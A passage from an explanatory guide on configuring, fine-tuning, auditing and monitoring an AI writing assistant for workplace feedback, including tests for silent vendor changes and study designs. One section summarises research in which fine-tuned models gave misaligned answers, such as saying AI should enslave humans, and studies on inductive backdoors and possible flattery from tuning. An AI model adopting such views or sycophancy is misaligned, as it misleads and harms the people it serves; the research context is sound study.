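| Without "Be candid" | 174 | 34 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Without "No headings" | 181 | 35 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

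"Be candid" has no visible effect, so the firm could remove it. The length limit works, but it leaves out twelve employees' explanations. The firm might keep the limit, add "Include any explanation the employee gave" and run the tasks again.

The firm should compare versions of the prompt task by task, because a model's drafts vary even when the prompt doesn't change. If removing a rule changes the result on ten tasks and nine of them change in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 2% of the time. Two rules can also prevent the same problem. If the prompt says both "Name one event" and "Mention any missed deadline", removing either may change nothing, while removing both may bring back "occasional challenges with timeline management". Before deleting two rules that each seem useless, the firm should test the prompt with both removed.

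The same prompt may serve several kinds of document, so each kind needs its own test run. A half-page limit that suits feedback could be too short for a client report, and "use 'I think'" might make an engineering finding sound like a guess. If a rule helps one kind of document and harms another, the firm can state when the rule applies or give each task its own prompt.

Examples often convey a style better than adjectives do, and at least one model could write a curt email only after being shown some that people had written. The instruction "Write 'The report was nine days late', not 'There were challenges with timelines'" leaves much less room for interpretation than "Be specific". The firm can also include two or three whole notes that its managers consider good.

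Examples have limits too. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 people's writing, given five samples from each person and a summary of what to say. The models came closer to a person's style in emails and news articles than in blogs and forum posts. More samples helped little, and detection software could still readily identify the results as AI-written. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the difference between genres suggests that examples help more with a fairly regular document, such as a review, than with casual chat.

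The sample notes should describe invented employees, so that a real person's lateness doesn't appear in a colleague's review. They also shouldn't come from the forty test tasks, because a model could then score well by copying.

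## What fine-tuning changes

Sample notes affect a draft only when they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model on such notes, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine which words it produces. After training, the consultancy's managers could type "Write this employee's performance feedback" with no house rules attached and still get half a page that names the Hadley report.

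Nobody can read a tuned model the way they can read a prompt. The firm can delete a bad rule from a prompt in a minute, but if a model learned an unwanted behavior from 500 notes, the firm has to find the notes responsible and train the model again.

### Training on the firm's own notes

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce approved answers. For performance feedback, it would go like this:

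1. Choose several hundred notes that the firm would be happy to see again.
2. For each note, list the facts the manager had, worded as staff would type them into the assistant.
3. Set some pairs of lists and notes aside for testing.
4. Train the model on the rest, so that each list of facts makes the matching note more probable.
5. Test copies saved at different stages of training, and keep the best.

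Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models to businesses, suggests fine-tuning on at least 100 examples and says quality matters more than quantity. It also says the examples should look like the requests the model will receive.

In step 4, the training program goes through each note one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.02 after "The Hadley report was", the penalty is 3.9. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.7. The program applies the same formula to every token, so it doesn't account for the fact that "nine days late" matters to the firm and a stock closing line doesn't.

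The lists of facts therefore need as much care as the notes. If a note mentions the client's phone call but its list doesn't, the model may learn to add phone calls that never happened. If the lists include employees' explanations but the notes usually omit them, the model may learn to omit them too.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the company recommends supervised tuning on the preferred answers first, then training on the pairs. Google's method is direct preference optimization, which in its standard form tries to raise this score:

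β × [ln(*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀) − ln(*R*₁ ÷ *R*₀)]

*P* and *R* are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, with subscript 0 for before training and 1 for after. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket equals 1.39. The score is then 0.69 with β at 0.5 and 0.14 with β at 0.1, so a low β pushes the model further from its original behavior. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends β values from 0.01 to 0.5 and at least 100 to 500 examples.

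The model can learn from any difference between the two answers. If the consultancy paired managers' short, blunt notes with the assistant's long, vague ones, the model might learn only to write short notes. A better pair has two notes of equal length and tone, only one of which mentions the late report.

### Who still offers it

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Tuned models run until OpenAI retires their base model, and it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, eight days later.

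OpenAI announced those two retirements three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, so a customer would probably have to use a prompt to recreate a house style in that model.

Google is still adding models that customers can tune. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised tuning became generally available for three smaller Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Google released several Gemini 4 models in the same weeks but had not announced tuning for any of them by November 23, so a customer who wants to tune a Gemini model has to use an older one.

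Using a tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as using the original, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. At the August 2026 price for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3,000 drafts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40.50 instead of $27, excluding input charges. The surcharge is trivial for a firm of this size, but writing 400 lists of facts at fifteen minutes each would take 100 hours.

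Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers fine-tuning through its Bedrock service. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and one Claude model, the 2024 Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic had retired that model from its own service in April. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say only that the company "may offer" fine-tuning.

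For models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, AWS bars new tuning jobs once it has scheduled a model for retirement (*Model lifecycle*). After the retirement date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer.

A vendor can retire a model before customers can tune its replacement, leaving them with nothing to tune. One customer described this situation in a post on Google's forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer's service ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down on June 17, 2026, and no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the firm can keep its own copy, but someone has to run and secure it.

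### What imitating fifty authors showed

Evidence that fine-tuning can remove a generic AI style comes from fiction and literary nonfiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programs imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what to write.

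The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250–650 words and had GPT-4o describe each one's content. In each training pair, the description was the input and the excerpt was the output, as with the consultancy's lists and notes. They left out the passages that the writers and models would have to imitate.

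The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favored the AI:

| Readers | Style, prompted | Quality, prompted | Style, tuned | Quality, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference look larger than it is. The odds ratio of 8.16 means writers chose the tuned model's passage 74% of the time, and the odds ratio of 1.87 means they chose it 58% of the time. Still, the writers' preference reversed. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the tuned ones.

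The median cost per author was $81, which covered training and 100,000 words of raw text but no human work, such as editing the output. Training on more of an author's text made no clear difference to readers' preferences.

These results show that a language model's generic style isn't fixed. Training removed it from these 2024 models, though putting twenty examples in a prompt didn't. Clichés were part of that style. Before tuning, they accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detector score and the writers' dislike of the passage, and after tuning they accounted for almost none.

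The case for fine-tuning is much weaker for a workplace assistant than for literary imitation. Each literary model had one author to imitate, while the consultancy has dozens of managers who disagree about how blunt to be. Readers judged the literary passages on style and quality, but workplace feedback can also be unfair to a real employee. A tuned model could write "I think you had some timing issues" in the manager's voice and still omit the Hadley report.

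The contest also favored the tuned models. They had trained on the rest of the author's work, including other parts of the books they were imitating, whereas the writers' instructions included only 20 excerpts. Each tuned model produced only one passage for the comparison, so the study is weak evidence of how often such a model writes a bad one.

Blind preference is also a limited test of good feedback. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that general readers mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while the writers discussed voice and technique. When 21 of the writers learned they had preferred AI passages, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own standards.

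### Choosing the training documents

A model fine-tuned on a firm's archive will reproduce the archive's faults. Burd and colleagues found that women in one organization got less specific advice than men on what to improve. A model trained on feedback like that could repeat the difference in every new draft, including drafts for managers who never wrote that way.

Recent notes carry the opposite risk, because the model would learn "areas for growth" as house style from any that managers wrote with the assistant. A second round of training on the tuned model's own output would reinforce the first round's mistakes. Successful tuning also makes assisted notes harder to identify, since detectors missed nearly all the tuned passages in the literary study. The firm should label assisted notes when it saves them.

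The safest material is probably a mix of old and new notes. The consultancy could take notes from before November 2022, have two people apply its coding rules to them, and discard any that are vague or leave out the employee's side. It could then ask current managers to write notes about invented employees, without using the assistant, to show how the firm wants to write now.

The firm also has to decide how much of each person's writing to use. If one director wrote 300 of 900 notes, a third of the training examples reflect that director's habits. The firm can cap the number of notes per manager or choose a few people as examples to follow. The makers of one call-center assistant did the latter, drawing on top performers' conversations. Either choice sets a standard for everyone, so the firm should make it openly and record the reasons.

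### Effects outside the training task

Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which coding requests were answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. Training on similar code didn't have this effect when the requests said the insecure code was for a computer-security class. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

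Later studies used training data closer to office writing. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced similar behavior by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the behavior.

Even harmless training data can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It sometimes answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

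A few hundred honest performance notes have little in common with deliberately flawed code, so training on them is unlikely to give the consultancy a model that advocates enslaving people. A milder side effect is more plausible. If many of the notes praise employees whose lists of facts show repeated failures, the model might also become more flattering when staff ask it to check a design. No study cited here tested for this effect, but the firm can test for it.

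### Auditing a tuned model

The audit should compare the tuned model with the original model when given the firm's best prompt. Comparing it only with the unprompted original would credit fine-tuning with improvements that a prompt could have made.

The forty paired tasks can serve as the held-out texts if the firm has kept them out of training. It should also exclude other notes about the same forty employees, since a mid-year note may describe the same late report. Here is an invented result:

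| | Original with prompt and examples | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Names the missed deadline | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Gives the employee's explanation | 33 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| States something not in the facts | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Average words | 178 | 182 |

The tuned model matches the house length and names the deadline, but it has also learned to leave out explanations, as the managers do. Suppose the two models differ on that point in 14 tasks, and the prompted model does better in 13 of them. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about twice in a thousand tests. The firm should also search the drafts for names and distinctive phrases from the training notes. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a similar check for copied text.

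For unrelated tasks, the firm can use ordinary work that wasn't in the training data, such as summarizing a contract, finding an error in a calculation or answering an engineer who wants to backdate a safety check. Raters compare both models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Detecting rare failures takes many attempts. If a model gives a seriously bad answer 1% of the time, an audit of 40 answers will miss the problem about two-thirds of the time, while an audit of 300 will miss it about 5% of the time.

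To find out whose style the model adopted, the firm can show several managers a batch of drafts from the tuned model and ask which colleague wrote them. If most name the same director, the cap on notes per manager didn't work. The firm can also run each list of facts through the model twice, changing only the employee's name and pronouns, and check whether the advice becomes less specific for women.

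The firm should repeat the audit whenever it retrains or changes the underlying model. It usually can't move a tuned model to another vendor, but it can reuse the training pairs.

### When examples in a prompt are the better choice

Google Cloud advises customers to find the best prompt before they consider tuning. A firm with a few hundred staff will often not need tuning after that. Two or three invented sample notes take an afternoon to write, work with any vendor's model and are easy to replace when the firm changes its mind about what good feedback is. They also let the firm use the newest models, many of which customers can't fine-tune.

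Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organization that produces thousands of similar documents a year, has many good examples, and still sees the same fault after testing its prompt carefully. It can also save money when every request includes long instructions. The consultancy writes several kinds of document in modest numbers, and its managers don't fully agree on how blunt a note should be. They would have to settle that before choosing training examples, and once they had, they could put the answer in the prompt.

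## Detecting when the vendor has changed the model or product

The consultancy tested its house style on one version of the vendor's system, whether it keeps that style in a prompt or a fine-tuned model. If feedback drafts read differently six months later, the firm should check whether the vendor changed something before looking for a change in its managers. The vendor may have made a change without announcing it or changing the name shown on the screen.

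### Why the same name can mean different behavior

Some model names are aliases, which a vendor can redirect to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers on their disclosures after release. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of the versions their aliases currently point to. Seven also ran a comparable chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed the exact version it used. Eight kept public release notes, which covered launches far more reliably than changes to models already in use.

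Pinning a version solves the alias problem, but other parts of the system can still change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to alter the parameters behind a given model name, but it says the software around the model, such as safety classifiers and the request router, can change and slightly alter the model's behavior. For example, the *Release notes* for November 3, 2026 list Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both months old by then, among the models whose text carries a watermark.

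A cloud company that resells a model can make changes of its own. Microsoft lets customers choose, for each deployment, to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade when the current version expires, or to opt out of upgrades. If a customer opts out, the deployment stops working when its model is retired. If the consultancy buys its assistant from a software firm, that firm makes this choice.

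### Fingerprinting an endpoint

Stability Monitor is a system for detecting changes from the outside, using only the answers an endpoint returns. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It works like this:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts several times each, for a total of 800 short requests.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding. Together, these embeddings are the endpoint's fingerprint.
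3. Take a new fingerprint every few hours and measure its distance from the first.
4. Estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.
5. Combine the evidence from successive fingerprints. When it passes a threshold, record a change and make the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

Step 3 uses a measure called energy distance. For each prompt, the program calculates:

2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

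Suppose old and new answers are 0.6 apart on average, while answers within each group are 0.4 apart. The energy distance is (2 × 0.6) − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.4. If the endpoint hadn't changed, old and new answers would also be about 0.4 apart, and the energy distance would be close to zero. A model can therefore give varied answers without setting off an alarm, as long as they vary in the same way as before.

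Step 4 is a permutation test. The program mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the total distance. If 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a total as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

To test the system, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server, took a fingerprint every hour and changed one thing at a time. They switched to another model family, upgraded the version, changed the software that runs the model, and stored the model's parameters at lower precision. The system detected each change at the next fingerprint. A small cut in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, took 18 fingerprints to detect, which would be more than two weeks at one fingerprint a day.

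These tests didn't include a new system prompt, which is one of the most likely ways for a vendor to change the length or layout of a feedback draft. Answers to very short requests may also be weak evidence of how a model writes half a page.

Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change alert, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. After an alert in December, another host, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed. The alert was correct, but a hardware switch doesn't necessarily make the model's feedback less candid.

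### A cheaper check

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only 15 requests per check, while a fingerprint requires hundreds. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time. But for a few prompts, called "border inputs", two first words are almost exactly tied, so the answer varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, which makes these prompts sensitive detectors.

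To find border inputs, the program sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing answers. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then sends each input three times at every later check.

Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers tested it on nine open-weight models that they had altered. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, B3IT scored 0.9. The best existing method that also relied only on a model's answers scored 0.88, at a cost of $67 a year.

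The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a model host, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

B3IT needs border inputs, which the researchers found for at most 78% of the 131 endpoints in a larger search. The user also has to control the temperature, which rules out most finished assistants. But the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change far too small for a manager to notice.

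A firm that uses an open-weight model through a host can also run its own copy and check whether the host's answers look typical of that copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose this test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Customers can't do this with a closed model because they have no copy of it.

The firm should read the vendor's terms before automating any check. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers explicitly restricted benchmarking or barred competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it. Such clauses are probably not aimed at an employer testing its own drafts, but written permission would remove the doubt.

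### False alarms from repeated tests

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives one about every twenty times it is run on an unchanged model. If the consultancy ran 90 independent daily tests and the model never changed, it should expect four or five false alarms, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99%. After a few, staff would probably start ignoring the alarms, including any real ones.

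The firm could require two positive tests in a row, but the chance of a false alarm over 90 pairs of tests would still be about 20%. It could instead divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which controls false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect. Daily comparisons with one baseline also aren't independent, because if the baseline drafts happened to be unusually good, every later batch would look worse.

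Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a test that a firm can repeat as often as it likes. It looks for a change in one chosen behavior, which a program scores from 0 to 1. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each pair of old and new answers by:

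(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) ÷ e^ε

Here φ is a betting rule, which their program learns from earlier pairs, and ε is the amount of change the user will tolerate. If the change is no larger than ε, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers that limit to 1%.

The consultancy could run a simple version in a spreadsheet. It sets ε to zero, and sets φ to 0.4 if a draft names the missed deadline and 0 if it doesn't. The spreadsheet multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the old draft names the deadline and the new one omits it, multiplies it by 0.6 in the opposite case, and leaves it unchanged if the drafts agree. Nine omissions with no improvements bring the stake to 1.4⁹, or 20.7, which is enough to declare a change. With one improvement, the consultancy would need eleven omissions.

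Each comparison needs an old draft that the firm hasn't already used, so five stored drafts for each of forty tasks would last for five monthly checks. The firm also has to decide in advance which direction of change it is worried about, because the bets made under this fixed rule would lose if the drafts became more candid.

Richter and colleagues tried the full method on three small models whose safety training they had removed, and measured toxicity. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time. False alarms stayed below 5%. In another experiment, the test needed only about 100 samples to detect that a second model was better at translation. The method isn't designed to find rare, isolated faults.

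Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance by measuring how much the scores changed when they adjusted the sampling settings or added examples to the prompt. A firm could base its tolerance on how much two of its managers usually differ, as in the paired-task test.

Fingerprints and border inputs show that something changed, but not whether the change affects the firm's work. An alarm from either is a reason to rerun the forty house tasks and read the drafts.

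### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

The house tasks also need to run in the product that staff use, as a case at Anthropic shows. Users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained for weeks in March and April 2026 that the tool had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the problem to three changes in the product, while the underlying models had stayed the same.

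The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because long waits could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the decision in a message in the product. When users complained, it added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been content with it, and others probably never touched the setting. Anthropic restored high as the default on April 7.

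The second was a bug in a change made on March 26. The product was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

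The third was an instruction about length, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. It limited responses to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final answer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. Anthropic then removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

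The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that Anthropic's employees often used different builds from the public.

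Early public explanations covered only part of the problem. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had attributed the lower effort setting to users' complaints about token use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, wrote that Anthropic had also pointed to its public changelog. Customers could have learned about the effort setting from the changelog, but not about a bug that Anthropic hadn't yet found.

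### What monitoring would have caught

Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so a firm monitoring an API endpoint with Stability Monitor or B3IT would have had no reason to see an alarm, even though the product its staff used had changed three times. Endpoint monitoring is better suited to faults in the infrastructure that serves the model. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

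Testing in the product would have been more likely to catch these changes, but could still have missed some. A tester who recorded the settings would have seen the lower effort level. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so running forty tasks in forty new conversations would have missed it. The length limits lasted four days, so a weekly test had about a 57% chance of falling within that period, and a monthly test about 13%.

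Even a well-timed test might have been too small. If a model names the deadline in 85% of drafts and a change lowers that to 82%, a test of forty tasks would show a difference of about one draft. Detecting that change reliably would take about 2,400 drafts from each version. The consultancy can expect to detect large changes, and to learn of some smaller ones from release notes.

Some customers measured the decline themselves. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had found a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security problems and task completion. Another customer, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later gave.

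Laurenzo's audit also measured how deeply the model reasoned. Cherny, writing as bcherny, disputed part of it, saying that one update had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without changing the reasoning. Anyone who compares saved records over time should check that the product still saves the same things.

### A monitoring schedule

Before monitoring begins, the consultancy should run the house tasks several times in one week to see how much the results vary when the product hasn't changed. If the length of a draft typically varies by 20 words from one run to the next, the average across ten tasks would rarely differ by more than about 27 words between two runs, so 30 words is a reasonable alarm level.

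This schedule would suit a firm with a few hundred staff:

| When | What to do | What counts as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, if the firm uses an endpoint directly | Send 15 border-input requests | Answers differ from the baseline for four days in a row |
| Weekly | Run ten house tasks in the staff product, check its settings and read the release notes | Average length shifts by over 30 words, or a setting has changed |
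| Monthly | Run all forty tasks, and resume a few old conversations after a break of over an hour | Eight fewer drafts name the missed deadline |
| A month before each review round, and after any announced change | Run all forty tasks five times and have two people read a sample | The drafts no longer meet the standard the firm set when it chose the product |

The four-day rule follows Chauvin and colleagues, who counted only changes that lasted at least four days. The monthly threshold matches the contract's pass mark and would produce a false alarm in roughly one year out of nine. It would detect a fall from 34 drafts to 24 about three times in four. After any alarm, the firm should repeat the test with new drafts before it changes a prompt or complains to the vendor.

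If the firm can use both the product and the endpoint behind it, running the same tasks in each helps locate the cause of a change. If only the product's drafts have changed, the likely cause is the product's system prompt, settings or memory. If both have changed, the cause is more likely to be the model or the systems that serve it. If neither has changed but managers' finished reviews have, the firm should look at how managers use the assistant.

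A firm can avoid some unexpected changes by locking its settings in advance. Since July 2026, Anthropic has been testing a feature that lets administrators on its Enterprise plans control which models and effort levels staff can use. A firm that uses the model through an API should set the effort level itself instead of relying on the default, which is high for Opus 4.8.

Release notes are worth reading in full because a change of style can take up one line among many technical ones. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Code changelog recorded that the product's design guidance now treats Inter and Space Grotesk as good default typefaces. That change might help explain why a company's reports had begun to look like everyone else's.

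One person should own the log. Microsoft recommends that every AI application have a named model owner, a documented upgrade policy, a record of retirement dates and a tested fallback. Each log entry should record the same details as the stored test drafts, plus the version of the firm's own prompt, the result and the decision. Here is an invented example:

| Date | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
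| March 2 | Weekly run | 181 words; effort high | None |
| March 9 | Weekly run | 143 words; effort medium | Repeat the run |
| March 10 | Repeat | 146 words; effort medium | Restore high effort |
| March 11 | Repeat | 179 words; effort high | Tell managers which drafts to check |

The firm should log its own changes too, or it may blame the vendor for a change in behavior caused by a line that someone in personnel added to the system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall propose that vendors disclose every change to a system prompt, classifier or router without waiting for evidence of an effect, and the same rule works well for an internal log.

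Staff complaints belong there too. If managers usually report three odd drafts a month, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one month in eighty. Without a record of the usual rate, nobody could tell whether eight was unusual. Each report should include the request, the draft and the time. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults in Claude Code.

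## Workplace studies that isolate the effect of the model

The consultancy can use its log to rule out a change by the vendor, but not to explain why staff now write differently. Suppose their messages to clients have become shorter since the firm introduced the assistant. The assistant could be the cause, but so could a new director who likes brevity. To find out, the firm has to estimate how the same people would have written in the same months without the assistant. It needs a comparison group for this, and its conclusion depends heavily on how it chooses one.

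### Random assignment by team

The strongest design assigns the assistant to teams at random. A firm with 400 staff in 40 teams of ten could give it to 20 randomly chosen teams and make the other 20 wait a year. Teams with harder clients or terser managers would be equally likely to fall in either group. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would usually produce, the assistant is the likely cause.

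The firm should randomly assign the assistant to whole teams instead of individuals because colleagues share norms. If only half of a team has the assistant, the other half reads those colleagues' messages every day and may start to copy them. Both halves would then change, and comparing them would show little of the assistant's effect.

Some people in the chosen teams will ignore the assistant. The firm should still compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

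Drawing whole teams has a cost. Ten people who share a manager write somewhat alike, so ten messages from one team carry less information than ten messages from ten teams. This formula gives the number of independent people that a clustered sample is worth:

people ÷ (1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation)

The within-team correlation is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between their teams. If that correlation is 0.1, the firm's 400 people provide as much information as 400 ÷ 1.9, or about 211, independent people.

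Suppose people's average message lengths have a standard deviation of 40 words. With 400 independent people, the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 words. If those 400 people work in 40 teams, the difference has to be about 15 words for the same chance of detection, and if the correlation between teammates is 0.3, it has to be more than 21. Studies of norms are especially likely to need these larger differences, because a strong team norm leads teammates to write alike.

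Making each team bigger adds little information. If the correlation between members of the same team is 0.1, a team of ten provides about as much information as five independent people, and a team of a hundred only as much as about nine. The firm learns much more by adding teams, and almost nothing by collecting more messages from the same people.

A firm with only four departments can't run a convincing trial by randomly assigning departments. There are six ways to choose two of the four, so even the largest possible gap, in either direction, would arise by chance a third of the time. With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose four, and that chance falls to about 3%. A trial therefore needs at least about eight teams, and with eight it can detect only large, consistent effects.

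### Staggered rollout

Many firms won't make half their staff wait a year but may be willing to introduce a tool in stages. The consultancy could switch on the assistant for ten teams each quarter, in random order, and at each stage compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) includes among its comparisons a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of a staggered deployment to 5,172 customer-support agents.

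The order has to be random. If the keenest managers go first, the early teams may change because of their managers.

The firm also has to compare late teams with teams that don't have the assistant yet, not with early teams. Suppose people rely on the assistant more each quarter, and the early teams' messages get five words shorter each quarter as a result. If a late team's messages also get five words shorter in its first quarter with the assistant, comparing it with the early teams would show no effect, even though the assistant affected both.

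A staggered rollout can measure only fairly quick effects, because the comparison ends when the last team gets the tool. With four quarterly stages, that happens after nine months. That period might include only one round of reviews at this firm, and norms could take longer to change. To measure slower effects, the firm could make the last ten teams wait an extra year, preferably with their members' agreement.

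### Difference-in-differences

Often someone has already decided who gets the tool. The firm can still compare the change over time in teams that have it with the change in teams that don't, which is called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented result for the average length of a message, in words:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the assistant | 120 | 96 | −24 |
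| Teams without it | 118 | 112 | −6 |
| Difference | 2 | −16 | −18 |

Messages became 24 words shorter in teams with the assistant. They also became six words shorter in teams without it, perhaps because the firm's clients had started to prefer brief messages. Subtracting those six words leaves an estimated reduction of 18 words due to the assistant.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The firm can't prove this, but it can check whether they were changing at the same rate beforehand. Suppose that in the previous year, messages in the teams that later got the assistant had already shortened from 132 words to 120, while the others stayed at 118. If that trend had continued, those teams' messages would have shortened by 12 words more than the others' without the assistant, so only six words of the estimated 18-word reduction would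 be attributable to it. A baseline that covers several years makes this check possible.

Even a sound estimate of −18 describes only aided text, not people's own norms.

### Before-and-after comparison

The weakest design has no comparison group. In the example above, a researcher using it would attribute all 24 words to the assistant. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) used this design to study a US state transportation department's pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Staff reported how they expected to use it and, after the pilot, how they had used it. Among those whose acceptance of the tool had declined, 86% had expected to use it for communication and 71% reported doing so. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if it had been, a change in workload or overoptimism could have caused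 it, and the survey had no group without Copilot to rule those out.

A before-and-after comparison is still useful for deciding whether to look further. It works best when a change is large and sudden and its date matches something specific in the log. It is least useful for value drift, which is slow enough that many other things can change in the meantime.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

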